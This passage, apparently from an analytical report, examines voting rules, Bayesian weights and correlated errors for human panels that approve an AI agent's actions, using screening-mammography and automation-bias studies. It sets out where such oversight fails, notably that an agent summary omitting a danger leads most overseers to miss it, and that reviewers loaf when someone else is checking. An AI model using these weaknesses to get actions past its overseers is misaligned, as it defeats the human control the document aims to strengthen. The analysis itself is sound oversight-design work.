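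Three large studies allow a comparison of these rules. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women in England, where disagreements went to arbitration. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands, where either reader could recall a woman and neither saw the other's answer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway, where the two readers discussed every mammogram that either had flagged and consulted a third if they could not agree.

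| Country and rule | Equivalent for an agent's action | Cancers found per 1,000 women | False recalls per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, first reader only | One overseer | 8.0 | 40 |
| England, either reader | Veto | At least 8.8 | 53 |
| England, after arbitration (actual practice) | Majority of three, or a group decision | 8.8 | 32 |
| Netherlands, first reader only | One overseer | 6.2 | 23 |
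| Netherlands, either reader (actual practice) | Veto | 7.0 | 29 |
| Norway, both readers | One approval of two | 4.8 | 24 |
| Norway, either reader | Veto | At least 6.2 | 96 |
| Norway, after discussion (actual practice) | Discussion, then a third person if needed | 6.2 | 34 |

The rows for rules that a country did not use are reconstructed from the readers' recorded answers. Women cleared after arbitration or discussion had no further tests, so the count misses some cancers that the either-reader rule would have found.

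The errors move as the formula predicts. Letting a second Dutch reader recall women raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women, but also raised false recalls from 23 to 29. In England, arbitration did better than the first reader alone on both measures, as a majority of three does in the running example. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in the records of 115,973 women at five UK screening services, collected to test an AI reader. The first readers would have recalled 5.5% of the women and detected 7.5 cancers per 1,000, while the services recalled 4.0% after arbitration and detected 8.0 per 1,000.

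Norway's figure of 96 false recalls is probably higher than a veto would produce there. Readers could trigger the discussion with a score of 2, "probably benign", and knew that a flag led only to a discussion. If every flag had meant a recall, they would presumably have flagged fewer women. People's error rates under one rule may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave under another.

Reviews of many studies consistently find that a second reader detects more cancers, but their findings on false recalls conflict. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* pooled 17 comparisons and found that double reading alone increased recalls, while double reading with arbitration reduced the odds of a recall by between 4% and 8%. The results varied considerably between studies. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening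 and diagnosis* (2019) include two conflicting estimates of the effect of adding a second reader and a way of settling disagreements. In one, based on three studies, false recalls fell from 50 to 40 per 1,000 women. In the other, based on four studies, they rose from 55 to 60 per 1,000, with a margin of error that includes no change. The Commission rated the certainty of both estimates as low.

Its panel of experts suggested that double reading helps most when the readers are inexperienced, and that it increases false recalls when both readers read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. English readers meet that standard, yet false recalls fell in England, so experience cannot be the whole explanation. Programmes also settle disagreements differently. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), one of the four studies, describes a Dutch programme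 where the two radiologists discussed each disagreement but still referred the woman if either of them continued to think it necessary, so each could veto a cancellation. They cancelled only 25 of 1,473 referrals after discussion, and one of those 25 women turned out to have cancer. An organisation that asks its overseers to "reach consensus" could likewise give each of them a veto if nobody can overrule the one who still objects.

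Duijm and colleagues also calculated what would happen if more people could trigger a referral. One radiologist alone found 4.6 cancers per 1,000 women, or 64% of all cancers, and made about 8 false referrals. If every positive answer from two radiologists and a pair of radiographers (the staff who take the images) had led to a referral, they would have found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 women, or 77%, and made about 15 false referrals. If readers missed cancers independently, two radiologists would have detected 87%, but the actual pair detected 69% even when every positive answer counted. This is not a clean test of independence, because the second reader could see the first one's opinion and some of the cancers may not have been visible to anyone at the time.

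Arbitration and discussion involve more than counting votes, because the person who settles a disagreement may be more experienced than the first two readers, knows that the case is difficult and can take more time over it. In the English trial, 13 centres used a third reader and 33 used a group (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*). Two of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall, so the arbitrators could clear a woman whom both had flagged. The equivalent for an agent would be a further review that could approve an action both overseers had blocked.

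To isolate the effect of counting votes, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined the separate answers of 101 American radiologists to a test set of 182 mammograms in random groups. On average, the radiologists recalled 76% of the women with cancer and 34% of those without. Majority rule improved both rates, and so did a threshold of 55%, halfway between the two averages. Most of the gain came from the first nine people. Depending on the threshold, a group of five could either detect 86% of the cancers with about the same rate of false recalls as one radiologist, or reduce false recalls to 23% while detecting as many cancers.

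These improvements are real but smaller than the formula predicts. If the radiologists' errors had been independent, a simple majority of five would have detected 91% of the cancers and recalled only 21% of the healthy women, which is better than both of those results. The radiologists answered separately, so copying cannot explain the shortfall. Presumably, some mammograms were hard for nearly all of them. Some agents' actions are likely to be hard for nearly everyone too, which makes the estimate of 16 vetoes for matching the automated check optimistic.

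Screening programmes also show that a third opinion need not add much work. Cooper and colleagues found that English readers disagreed about only 3.4% to 3.6% of women, so few cases needed a third look. However, some second readers could see the first reader's answer, which made them more likely to agree with a recall. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed 39% of the time without seeing that answer and 33% of the time after seeing it. If two overseers review an agent's action in turn and a third decides only when they disagree, hiding the first answer from the second overseer helps to ensure that the third sees the difficult cases.

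Norway's follow-up data give an idea of how often overruling an objection means missing a cancer. After discussion, readers dismissed 30,242 women whom at least one of them had flagged, and nine in ten of these cases had begun as a disagreement. Within two years, and before their next screening, 117 of the women had a cancer diagnosis. This was more than twice the rate among women whom both readers had cleared, so the objections were informative. The next screening found cancer in another 277. Even if all 394 cancers were already detectable at the first screening, recalling all the dismissed women would have produced about 76 false recalls for each cancer found. If only the 117 were detectable, the figure would have been about 257. The Dutch readers' veto produced far fewer, between six and seven additional false recalls for each additional cancer.

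## Giving some overseers more weight

A threshold rule counts every vote equally, even if one overseer is much better than the others at recognising harmful actions. A weighted rule can count that overseer's vote for more. The best weights follow from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. They depend only on how often each overseer approves safe actions and how often each approves harmful ones.

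### Deriving the weights

If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the odds that a request is safe are 99 to 1 before anyone votes. An overseer in the running example approves 90% of safe requests and 30% of harmful ones. An approval is three times as likely for a safe request as for a harmful one, so it multiplies the odds by 3. A block is seven times as likely for a harmful request (70% against 10%), so it divides the odds by 7. If the overseers make their mistakes independently, we can do this for each vote in turn. Two approvals and one block give 99 × 3 × 3 ÷ 7, or about 127 to 1, the same ratio we found in the previous section by counting the safe and harmful requests with two approvals.

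The action is worth allowing if these final odds are higher than the ratio of the loss from a harmful action to the gain from a safe one. Dividing both sides by the initial odds leaves the stakes ratio B on the right. Taking logarithms then turns the multiplication into addition, so that each vote has a weight:

Weight of an approval = ln(p_S ÷ p_H)

Weight of a block = ln((1 − p_H) ÷ (1 − p_S))

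The action should go ahead if the total weight of the approvals, minus the total weight of the blocks, exceeds ln B.

If an overseer is right with the same probability p about safe and harmful actions, both weights equal ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Nitzan and Paroush derived this simpler formula in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Ben-Yashar and Nitzan extended the theory in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997).

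Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2006), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, give each person a single weight in the general rule by adding their approval and block weights. They count only the people who approve and raise the required total to compensate. The decisions are the same when everyone votes. But if someone is away, the one-weight version would count the absence as a block, while the version above adds nothing to either side, which is correct if the absence has nothing to do with the request.

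### When an expert should prevail

Suppose B is 1, and an expert disagrees with three colleagues who are each right 70% of the time about both kinds of action. Each colleague's vote has a weight of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, and the three together have a weight of 2.54. An expert who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94 and should prevail against all three. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, which outweighs two of the colleagues but not all three.

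With the better expert, equal votes and a coin toss for ties would make the four right 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the expert alone. With the 90% expert, the four would be right 85% of the time under equal votes and 91% under the weighted rule, which is barely better than the expert alone.

In that second case, the weighted rule amounts to giving everyone one vote and letting the expert break ties. *Casting votes of antecedents play a key role in successful sequential decision-making* points out, crediting Shapley and Grofman, that many different sets of weights lead to the same decisions. An organisation therefore rarely needs exact weights. But the stakes do matter. If B were 5, the total would have to exceed ln 5, or 1.61. The 95% expert could still block an action alone, but could not get one approved against all three colleagues, because the total would be only 2.94 − 2.54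 = 0.40.

When overseers are closer in ability, weights add little. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a committee with two members who are right 65% of the time and three who are right 80% of the time. The best rule gives the weaker two half a vote each and is right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for a simple majority. They also show that when all members want the same result, equal votes can give the weaker ones a reason to vote against their own opinion, but the best weights give no one such a reason.

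### Approvals and blocks are not equally informative

The next table applies the general formula to overseers from earlier sections. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands its testers approved, so the testers' row uses 97% as a stand-in, which is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve.

| Overseer | Safe approved | Harmful approved | Weight of an approval | Weight of a block |
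|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 90% | 30% | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 0.51 | 1.69 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest information | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.27 | 1.68 |
| Anthropic's testers | 97% (assumed) | 86.4% | 0.12 | 1.51 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | Never blocks |

A reviewer like Anthropic's testers approves nearly everything, so an approval is weak evidence of safety and a block is much stronger evidence of danger. For such a reviewer, a block has about 13 times the weight of an approval. The ratio would be about 11 if the testers actually approved 95% of safe commands and about 19 if they approved 99%, so a block would far outweigh an approval either way. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, approvals from reviewers with the fullest information had more than twice the weight, but their blocks had about the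 same weight. These weights are approximate because the groups were small.

Weights based on overall accuracy would be badly wrong. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time, and the simpler formula would give that person a weight of 4.6, compared with 2.2 for an overseer from the running example, who is right about 90% of the time. The formula with separate rates gives the first person's approvals no weight, since they are equally likely whether the request is safe or harmful.

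### A veto or a large weight

In the first section's example of a weighted rule, a database administrator with a weight of 2 has a veto, because the two colleagues with a weight of 1 each together total only 2, short of the required 3. If the organisation adds a third colleague with a weight of 1 and leaves the required total at 3, the three colleagues can approve a change that the administrator opposes, even though nobody decided to remove the veto.

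In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, a study of automated controls on AI agents, Besanson (2026) states that a weighted sum preserves a member's veto only if the required total is greater than the combined weight of all the other members. For example, if three controls have a weight of 1 each, any two can overrule the third when the required total is 2, but not when it is 2.5.

The same thing can happen with the weights from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a security reviewer who is right 95% of the time blocks an action when B is 5, and colleagues from the running example all approve it. Four approvals add 4.39 and the reviewer's block subtracts 2.94, leaving 1.45. That is below the threshold of 1.61, so the action stays blocked. A fifth approval raises the result to 2.55, and the action goes ahead. Each time B triples, overruling the reviewer takes one more approval. The five colleagues' agreement would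 justify the decision if they made their mistakes independently, but overseers who share a mistake can overrule a correct objection.

Besanson argues that some requirements, such as whether an agent has authority to act, should not be open to this kind of trade. Every action should have to satisfy them, and weighted scores should only help to choose among the actions that do. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, also object to weighted sums because enough support can offset any concern. They warn, too, that giving everyone a veto routinely causes deadlock. They tested a compromise that preserved some objections and resolved others by rule. It accepted two of six proposals, and three after one revision. The evaluators were AI models and there were only six proposals, so the test shows that such a rule can run, but not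 how well it would work for people.

The formula for the weights also supports treating a legal objection as a constraint. Engineers who cannot tell a lawful transfer of customer data from an unlawful one approve both equally often. Their p_S therefore equals their p_H for that kind of harm, and their approvals have a weight of zero, so no number of them should outweigh a lawyer's objection. It would be a mistake to use weights based on the engineers' skill at spotting technical faults against a legal objection. Making the objection a constraint avoids this mistake without anyone having to measure the engineers' legal judgment. The same applies to security objections if the other overseers know nothing about security.

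The main argument against an absolute veto is that it ignores how sure the objector is. A lawyer with a slight doubt about a transfer stops it just as firmly as one who is certain that it is unlawful. A veto is equivalent to a block with infinite weight, which under the formula only an overseer who never blocks a safe action would receive.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. If a harmful action does 495 times as much damage as a safe one does good, blocking is right whenever the chance of harm, given all the evidence, is above about 0.2%. A slight doubt may well be enough to justify blocking, so ignoring how sure the lawyer is loses little. If the damage is only 10 times the benefit, blocking is right only when the chance of harm is above about 9%, and an absolute veto could stop many actions worth allowing. An organisation could therefore reserve absolute vetoes for grave harms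 and for matters that only the objector understands, and ask for a probability in other cases.

A constraint can also apply to a type of action instead of one person's objection. In Anthropic's auto mode, the automated check is designed never to approve actions in a category called "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who still want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

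### Estimating each overseer's accuracy

A weighted rule requires an estimate of how well each person judges. Organisations could ask people who know the overseers, and *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a system in which judges score experts by how competent they believe each one is. But people seem to be poor at estimating this. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 experts in fields such as medicine and ecology to rate how well they and the others at their workshop would answer factual questions. The experts' self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, and ratings generally rose with experience. But the ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy, and the correlation was not statistically significant in any of the six workshops. Each workshop used only five to ten questions, so the study may have missed a modest relationship.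 *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* likewise found no clear differences in accuracy by age, title or type of employer among 76 experts.

Planted requests with known answers measure accuracy directly, but in a small sample, someone may answer ten out of ten correctly and get an infinite weight from ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) avoids this by adding imaginary answers to each person's record. Adding one right answer and one wrong answer changes ten out of ten to eleven out of twelve, which gives odds of 11 to 1 and a weight of 2.40.

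They also simulated panels of five to see how many test items the weights require. They compared log-odds weights taken directly from the scores with a cruder weight, the score minus one half. In a panel chosen to maximize the difference between the two, the log-odds weights did better once each member had answered about 13 items. When the simulation drew each member's ability at random, the log-odds weights needed about 60 items per member to do better. With very few items, the version with imaginary answers beat both.

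Panels that oversee agents need even more data, because each overseer has two rates to estimate, one for harmful requests and one for safe ones, and harmful requests are rare. If an overseer catches 14 of 20 planted harmful requests, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. If they also approve 90% of safe requests, the correct weight for their approval could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8. The weight for their block is less uncertain, at about 1.6 to 2.1, because it depends heavily on how often they block safe requests. Their overall block rate estimates that well, since nearly all requests are safe.

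If 1 in 100 requests is harmful, it takes about 2,000 requests to get 20 harmful ones. Planting harmful requests more often gives faster results but may make overseers more alert than usual.

Test scores may also be a poor guide to performance on a different task. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, choosing people by their scores on screening tests produced only modest gains in a team's accuracy on a real-world task. Even on a single test, a short record is a rough guide. *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* calculated that scores on half of a 30-question general knowledge quiz would identify the better of two people on the other half 79% of the time. An overseer who is good at judging database changes may be much worse at judging payments, but giving each person a separate weight for each of five types of action would require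 100 planted harmful requests per person, at 20 per type.

Past outcomes are easier to collect, but an organisation learns only what happened after the actions it allowed. Under a veto rule, every overseer approved all of those actions, so they all have the same record. Under a two-of-three rule, the records differ but are misleading. Each overseer in the running example approves 30% of all harmful requests but 71% of the harmful requests that go ahead, because a request needs two approvals to go ahead. If the organisation used only those outcomes to calculate weights, an approval would get a weight of 0.26 instead of 1.10. To correct this, the organisation could investigate a random sample of blocked requests, or run them on a copy of the system where they can do no damage.

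### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. They developed the method for medical records. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of labelled videos, describes it in four steps, and *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives formulas for yes-or-no votes. Applied to overseers, it works as follows:

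1. For each request, make a first guess at the probability that it is safe, such as the share of overseers who approved it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each overseer's rates. To get p_S, add up the probabilities for the requests that the overseer approved and divide by the total for all requests. Do the same with the probabilities of harm to get p_H. The average probability of harm gives the share of harmful requests.
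3. Use Bayes' theorem and the new rates to recalculate the probability that each request is safe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

One method gives less weight to overseers who often disagree with reliable colleagues, then uses the new weights to re-estimate who is reliable. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), this method does better than majority voting when the people or models giving the answers make different kinds of error.

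Without known answers, the method needs at least three overseers. Two overseers' votes can combine in four ways, which gives three independent proportions, but the method has to estimate five unknowns: two rates for each overseer and the share of harmful requests. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two raters, both AI models, but started it from 400 items that people had already labelled. Known answers also help identify which of the two groups of requests is harmful, which votes alone cannot do.

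The method assumes that overseers make their mistakes independently, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls its key assumption. If most overseers miss the same danger, the calculation will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and give less weight to the one person who noticed it. The calculation can also settle on estimates that are not the best overall, and a different first guess may lead to different weights.

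The method is hard to test on real experts because nobody knows the right answers, which is also why people use it. *A Mathematical Framework for Combining Decisions of Multiple Experts* used a related method to diagnose malaria from images of cells, and tested it on simulated experts for this reason. Combining the judgments of nine simulated experts gave more than 95% accuracy, even when their average accuracy was below 60%. Real experts who share blind spots would probably do worse.

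### Stated confidence and incentives

An organisation could ask overseers how sure they are about each request and weight their judgments accordingly, instead of giving each overseer a fixed weight. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, tested this with 21 students in groups of three. Each student watched a rapid sequence of red and blue disks, guessed whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it, and stated a probability of being right. Group members saw different sequences from the same coin, which kept their evidence independent. Suppose one member is 76% sure and the other two, who disagree with the first, are each 51% sure. The first gets a weight of 1.15 and the others get 0.04 each, so the group should follow the first member.

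Weighting the students' answers by confidence gave the best available answer 76.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a simple majority. Real discussion also reached 76.2%, although the groups gave confident members less influence than the formula would. The advantage over majority voting would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the experimenters designed two of the four scenarios so that the two rules would disagree.

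Confidence was useful here because the students could sense how clear their evidence was. People reviewing an agent's work may not be able to do this. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants were usually confident in their code even when they had missed a hidden fault. Weighting their judgments by confidence would have given those mistakes more influence.

Once weights depend on a score, overseers also have a reason to improve the score instead of their judgment. If the score is agreement with colleagues, they can raise it by guessing how the others will vote. If it is overall accuracy, they can approve everything. If it comes from past outcomes, blocking is the safe choice, because nobody finds out that a blocked action was harmless. Meyen and colleagues addressed this problem for stated confidence with a lottery that gave groups the best chance of winning when their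 stated probability was accurate. That works only if someone later learns the right answer, so a lottery for overseers would have to rely mainly on planted requests. These would have to look like ordinary requests, or overseers could save their attention for the tests.

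## When overseers make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that overseers make mistakes independently, but the American radiologists who read the same test mammograms apparently did not. Overseers of an AI agent have another reason to make the same mistakes, because they may all rely on the agent's description of the action it proposes.

*Error correlation* is the degree to which overseers make their mistakes on the same actions. Suppose two overseers each approve 30% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 9% of these requests (30% of 30%). If the same requests always fool them both, both approve 30%. The correlation is the distance that the real figure has travelled from 9% towards 30%, so if both approve 19.5%, the correlation is 0.5. For two overseers who each approve harmful requests at rate p:

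Error correlation = (share of harmful requests that both approve − p²) ÷ (p − p²)

The same calculation with safe requests shows whether their false blocks coincide.

Frequent agreement is not evidence of correlated errors. Two overseers who never make a mistake always agree. Even if their mistakes are independent, two overseers from the running example agree on about 82% of requests, and two who judge like Anthropic's testers (assuming again that they approve 97% of safe commands) agree on about 94%, because they approve nearly everything. Calculating the correlation between votes on safe and harmful requests together is also misleading, since good overseers vote alike when they recognise the same dangers. If half of all requests were harmful, the votes of two overseers from the running example would have a correlation of 0.38 even if their mistakes were independent.

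### A panel that sometimes shares one judgment

Suppose that on half of all requests the three overseers in the running example in effect make a single judgment, as reliable as any one of theirs, and that they judge the other half independently. Under a veto, the panel approves 30% of harmful requests when it shares a judgment and 2.7% when it does not, an average of 16.4%. The other rules work the same way:

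| Rule | Harmful approved, independent errors | Harmful approved, half shared | False blocks per 1,000, independent errors | False blocks per 1,000, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 30.0% | 30.0% | 99 | 99 |
| 1 of 3 | 65.7% | 47.9% | 1 | 50 |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 21.6% | 25.8% | 28 | 63 |
| 3 of 3 (veto) | 2.7% | 16.4% | 268 | 184 |

All the results move towards those of a single overseer. The veto produces six times as many false approvals but about a third fewer false blocks, because the overseers now tend to block the same safe requests. A majority makes more mistakes of both kinds than before, though still fewer than a single overseer would.

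Shared judgments don't change the choice between a veto and a majority. When all three overseers share a judgment, every rule gives the same result, so the rules differ only on the remaining requests, where they differ exactly as before. A veto is still better than a majority once a harmful action does more than about 127 times as much damage as a safe one does good.

The correlation matters much more to whether the panel is worth using at all. Of 1,000 requests, about 806 safe ones and 1.6 harmful ones now receive three approvals. Unanimous approval therefore justifies allowing an action only if the damage from a harmful action is less than about 493 times the benefit of a safe one. The limit is 2,673 times for independent overseers and 297 times for a single overseer. In an earlier example, safe database changes were worth $200 each and harmful ones cost $100,000, a ratio of 500. Compared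 with blocking everything, a panel with vetoes would gain about $117,000 per 1,000 requests if errors were independent, but lose about $2,000 if half the judgments were shared.

Adding more overseers with vetoes would not help much. A fourth would raise the limit from 493 to 500, and a fifth would lower it to 488. At least 15% of harmful requests get through no matter how many overseers vote, because every overseer approves them. Each new overseer also blocks more safe requests.

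Theorists often model this kind of dependence with an "opinion leader", an outside source that voters sometimes follow. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the leader's influence into covariance and correlation, so results from one kind of model can carry over to the other. In the example, sharing a judgment half the time translates to an error correlation of exactly 0.5.

### Different patterns behind the same correlation

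Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion can survive some dependence between voters. *More, better or different?* (2024) includes the result among the later versions of the jury theorem. What matters is the average correlation, and the variance of the share of overseers who approve shows why. If each of n overseers approves a kind of action at rate p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, that variance is:

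p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, so the share of approvals approaches p, and a majority is almost certain to be right if each member usually is. If ρ stays at 0.5, the variance never falls below half its value for one person. Measured by variance, three overseers are then equivalent to one and a half independent ones, and a thousand to about two. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) concludes that adding highly correlated voters is of little use, since they will vote the same way.

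But the average correlation is not enough to predict a panel's mistakes. In the next table, each overseer approves 30% of harmful requests, and in the last three rows the correlation between any two overseers is 0.5.

| How the three overseers' mistakes coincide | Harmful approved by a majority | Harmful approved under a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| All share one judgment half the time | 25.8% | 16.4% |
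| Each separately copies the same source 71% of the time | 28.3% | 15.1% |
| Correlation between pairs only | 34.2% | 12.2% |

In the last row, a majority of three does worse than one overseer alone because mistakes there tend to come in pairs, and two mistaken overseers outvote the third. In the extreme case where each harmful request fools either two overseers or none, each overseer can have an error rate of 30% while 45% of harmful requests get two approvals. Majority voting would let all of those requests through, but letting any one overseer veto a request would block them.

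For the pattern in the last row, the chance that a majority of three is right has a simple formula, where p is the chance that each member is right:

p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3ρ)

If members are right more often than not, a majority of three is more accurate than a single member only when the correlation is below one third. Kaniovski (2008) proved a related general result: positive correlation makes a jury less accurate, and enlarging the jury can lower its accuracy up to a certain size before raising it. A second theorem identifies voting patterns in which correlation doesn't affect accuracy.

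Large panels are especially sensitive to these patterns. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, which is the detection rate in the running example. The advisers are AI systems, but the arithmetic also applies to people. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables behind their answers, this happened about once in 2,000 cases, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67. A hidden correlation of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.32 between the answers themselves. Fourteen people who all shared one judgment in 32% of cases and judged independently in the rest would have the same correlation between their answers, but they would all be wrong in nearly 10% of cases, over six times as often as in the simulation.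 Anyone who estimates the risk of a unanimous mistake from pairwise correlations alone could easily be wrong by that much.

### The limits of common evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, describe a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating with each other. If public data make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong. The advisers will also go wrong together if they all rely on the same mistaken theory or if the weather gives them all headaches.

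Each of these has a counterpart in the oversight of agents. All the overseers see the same agent summary and approval screen, and either may omit a detail. Overseers with the same training tend to look for the same dangers and miss the same ones. A release deadline on a Friday evening affects everyone on a panel, as the weather affected the economists.

Suppose all the overseers read the same summary, which reveals the danger in 75% of harmful requests, and each overseer catches 90% of those. In the other 25%, the summary omits the danger and each overseer catches only 10%. Each overseer still catches 70% overall, as in the running example, but the error correlation is now 0.57. A majority of three approves 26.4% of harmful requests. A majority of 101 would approve about 25%, which is the share of harmful requests whose summary omits the danger. Similarly, Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem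 implies that, under premises they consider realistic, large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

When the summary is misleading, most overseers miss the danger, so adding people under majority rule again makes detection worse. Condorcet's theorem requires overseers to be both independent and competent, meaning right more often than wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey describes a tension between these conditions. Among requests with equally misleading summaries, the overseers' remaining mistakes may well be independent, but the overseers are not competent in this sense. They are usually right across all harmful requests, but there they are not independent.

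Giving each overseer a veto works better here than a majority vote, as long as each has some chance of noticing the danger without help from the summary. Three overseers with vetoes would let through 18.3% of the harmful requests, and ten would let through 8.7%. If the screen contained no trace of the danger, adding overseers would not bring the figure below 25%.

### Automation bias in crews

People who work with an automated aid tend to notice what it flags and overlook what it doesn't, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction despite other evidence. An aid's mistakes reach everyone who uses it, so it could easily cause a whole panel to make the same mistake.

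*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flying tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events requiring a response. The aid missed six events. Students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid improved overall performance, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, but the remaining errors were concentrated where the aid had failed.

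A second experiment tested whether a crewmate would prevent this. In it, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, all with an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons while the co-pilot helped monitor the display and worked through multiplication problems. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. They still missed an average of 1.85 (31%) of the six events the aid missed and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and crew size made no significant difference to either number. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

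Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the comparison and likewise concluded that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make these errors. Having to do arithmetic probably limited how much the co-pilots could contribute, and a study of this size could have missed a modest benefit from working in teams. An AI agent's summary also differs from a flight alarm. But overseers who fit reviews around their own work are in much the same position as the co-pilots.

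The second experiment also tested three ways of training students and an on-screen reminder. Students whose training explained both types of error followed 2.59 of the wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they had to verify every instruction, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, had no significant effect. None of the training reduced the number of missed events. A banner asking overseers to check carefully would therefore probably help little, particularly against dangers that the agent fails to mention.

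### Less effort when someone else is checking

A crew can fail to outperform one person even without shared mistakes, if each member makes less effort because someone else is also watching. Psychologists call this *social loafing*. It lowers each person's detection rate, whereas correlated errors can leave those rates unchanged but cause people to miss the same things. The two problems have different remedies, so it is useful to know which one has weakened a panel. Skitka's experiment could not distinguish between them because it did not measure how closely each person was monitoring.

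In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant while an automated system diagnosed the state of its reaction chambers. Participants could check each diagnosis against the raw data by clicking on two readings. Some worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while those who believed they had a partner fully checked 85.

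The two partners together checked 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone. If they had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 119, so there is no sign that they neglected the same ones. Two people who each made as much effort as those working alone would have covered about 137. Reduced effort can therefore account for the whole shortfall. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the figures count checks made rather than dangers caught.

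Cymek's later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on their team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than individuals. Those who expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams of two did better than individuals.

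In the running example, a 25% loss would reduce each overseer's detection rate from 70% to 52.5%. Even if their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would then approve 46% of harmful requests, compared with 30% for one fully attentive overseer and 11% for three overseers under a veto rule. Majority rule becomes worse than one attentive overseer when each overseer's detection rate falls below about 64%, while a veto rule does so only below about 33%.

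Adding overseers may make the loss worse. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each additional person reduces individual reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, crews of two or three are more reliable than one person, but reliability eventually falls as crews grow larger. Cheng's *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005) reaches the same conclusion with an economic model in which people leave the work to others.

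Checking in sequence causes similar problems. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. The second inspectors, who could see that the first made almost no errors, checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people inspecting alone.

*Lean back or lean in?* tested a robot as the first inspector. Forty-two students looked for defects on images of circuit boards, and half of them received boards that the robot had apparently already inspected and marked. The robot marked every defect correctly until the final quarter of the experiment, when it missed five. On average, students working after the robot missed 34% of these five defects, compared with 16% for students working alone. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and took their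 time. The students working after the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they saw, which an organisation could not detect from how long overseers spend on a page or how far they scroll. Many overseers will see a request only after an automated check has passed it, and they could become less attentive in the same way.

### Double-checking medication

For decades, hospitals have asked two people to approve the same action. For many drugs, two nurses must confirm the patient, drug and dose before either gives the drug. Since either nurse can stop the dose, this is a veto rule with two overseers.

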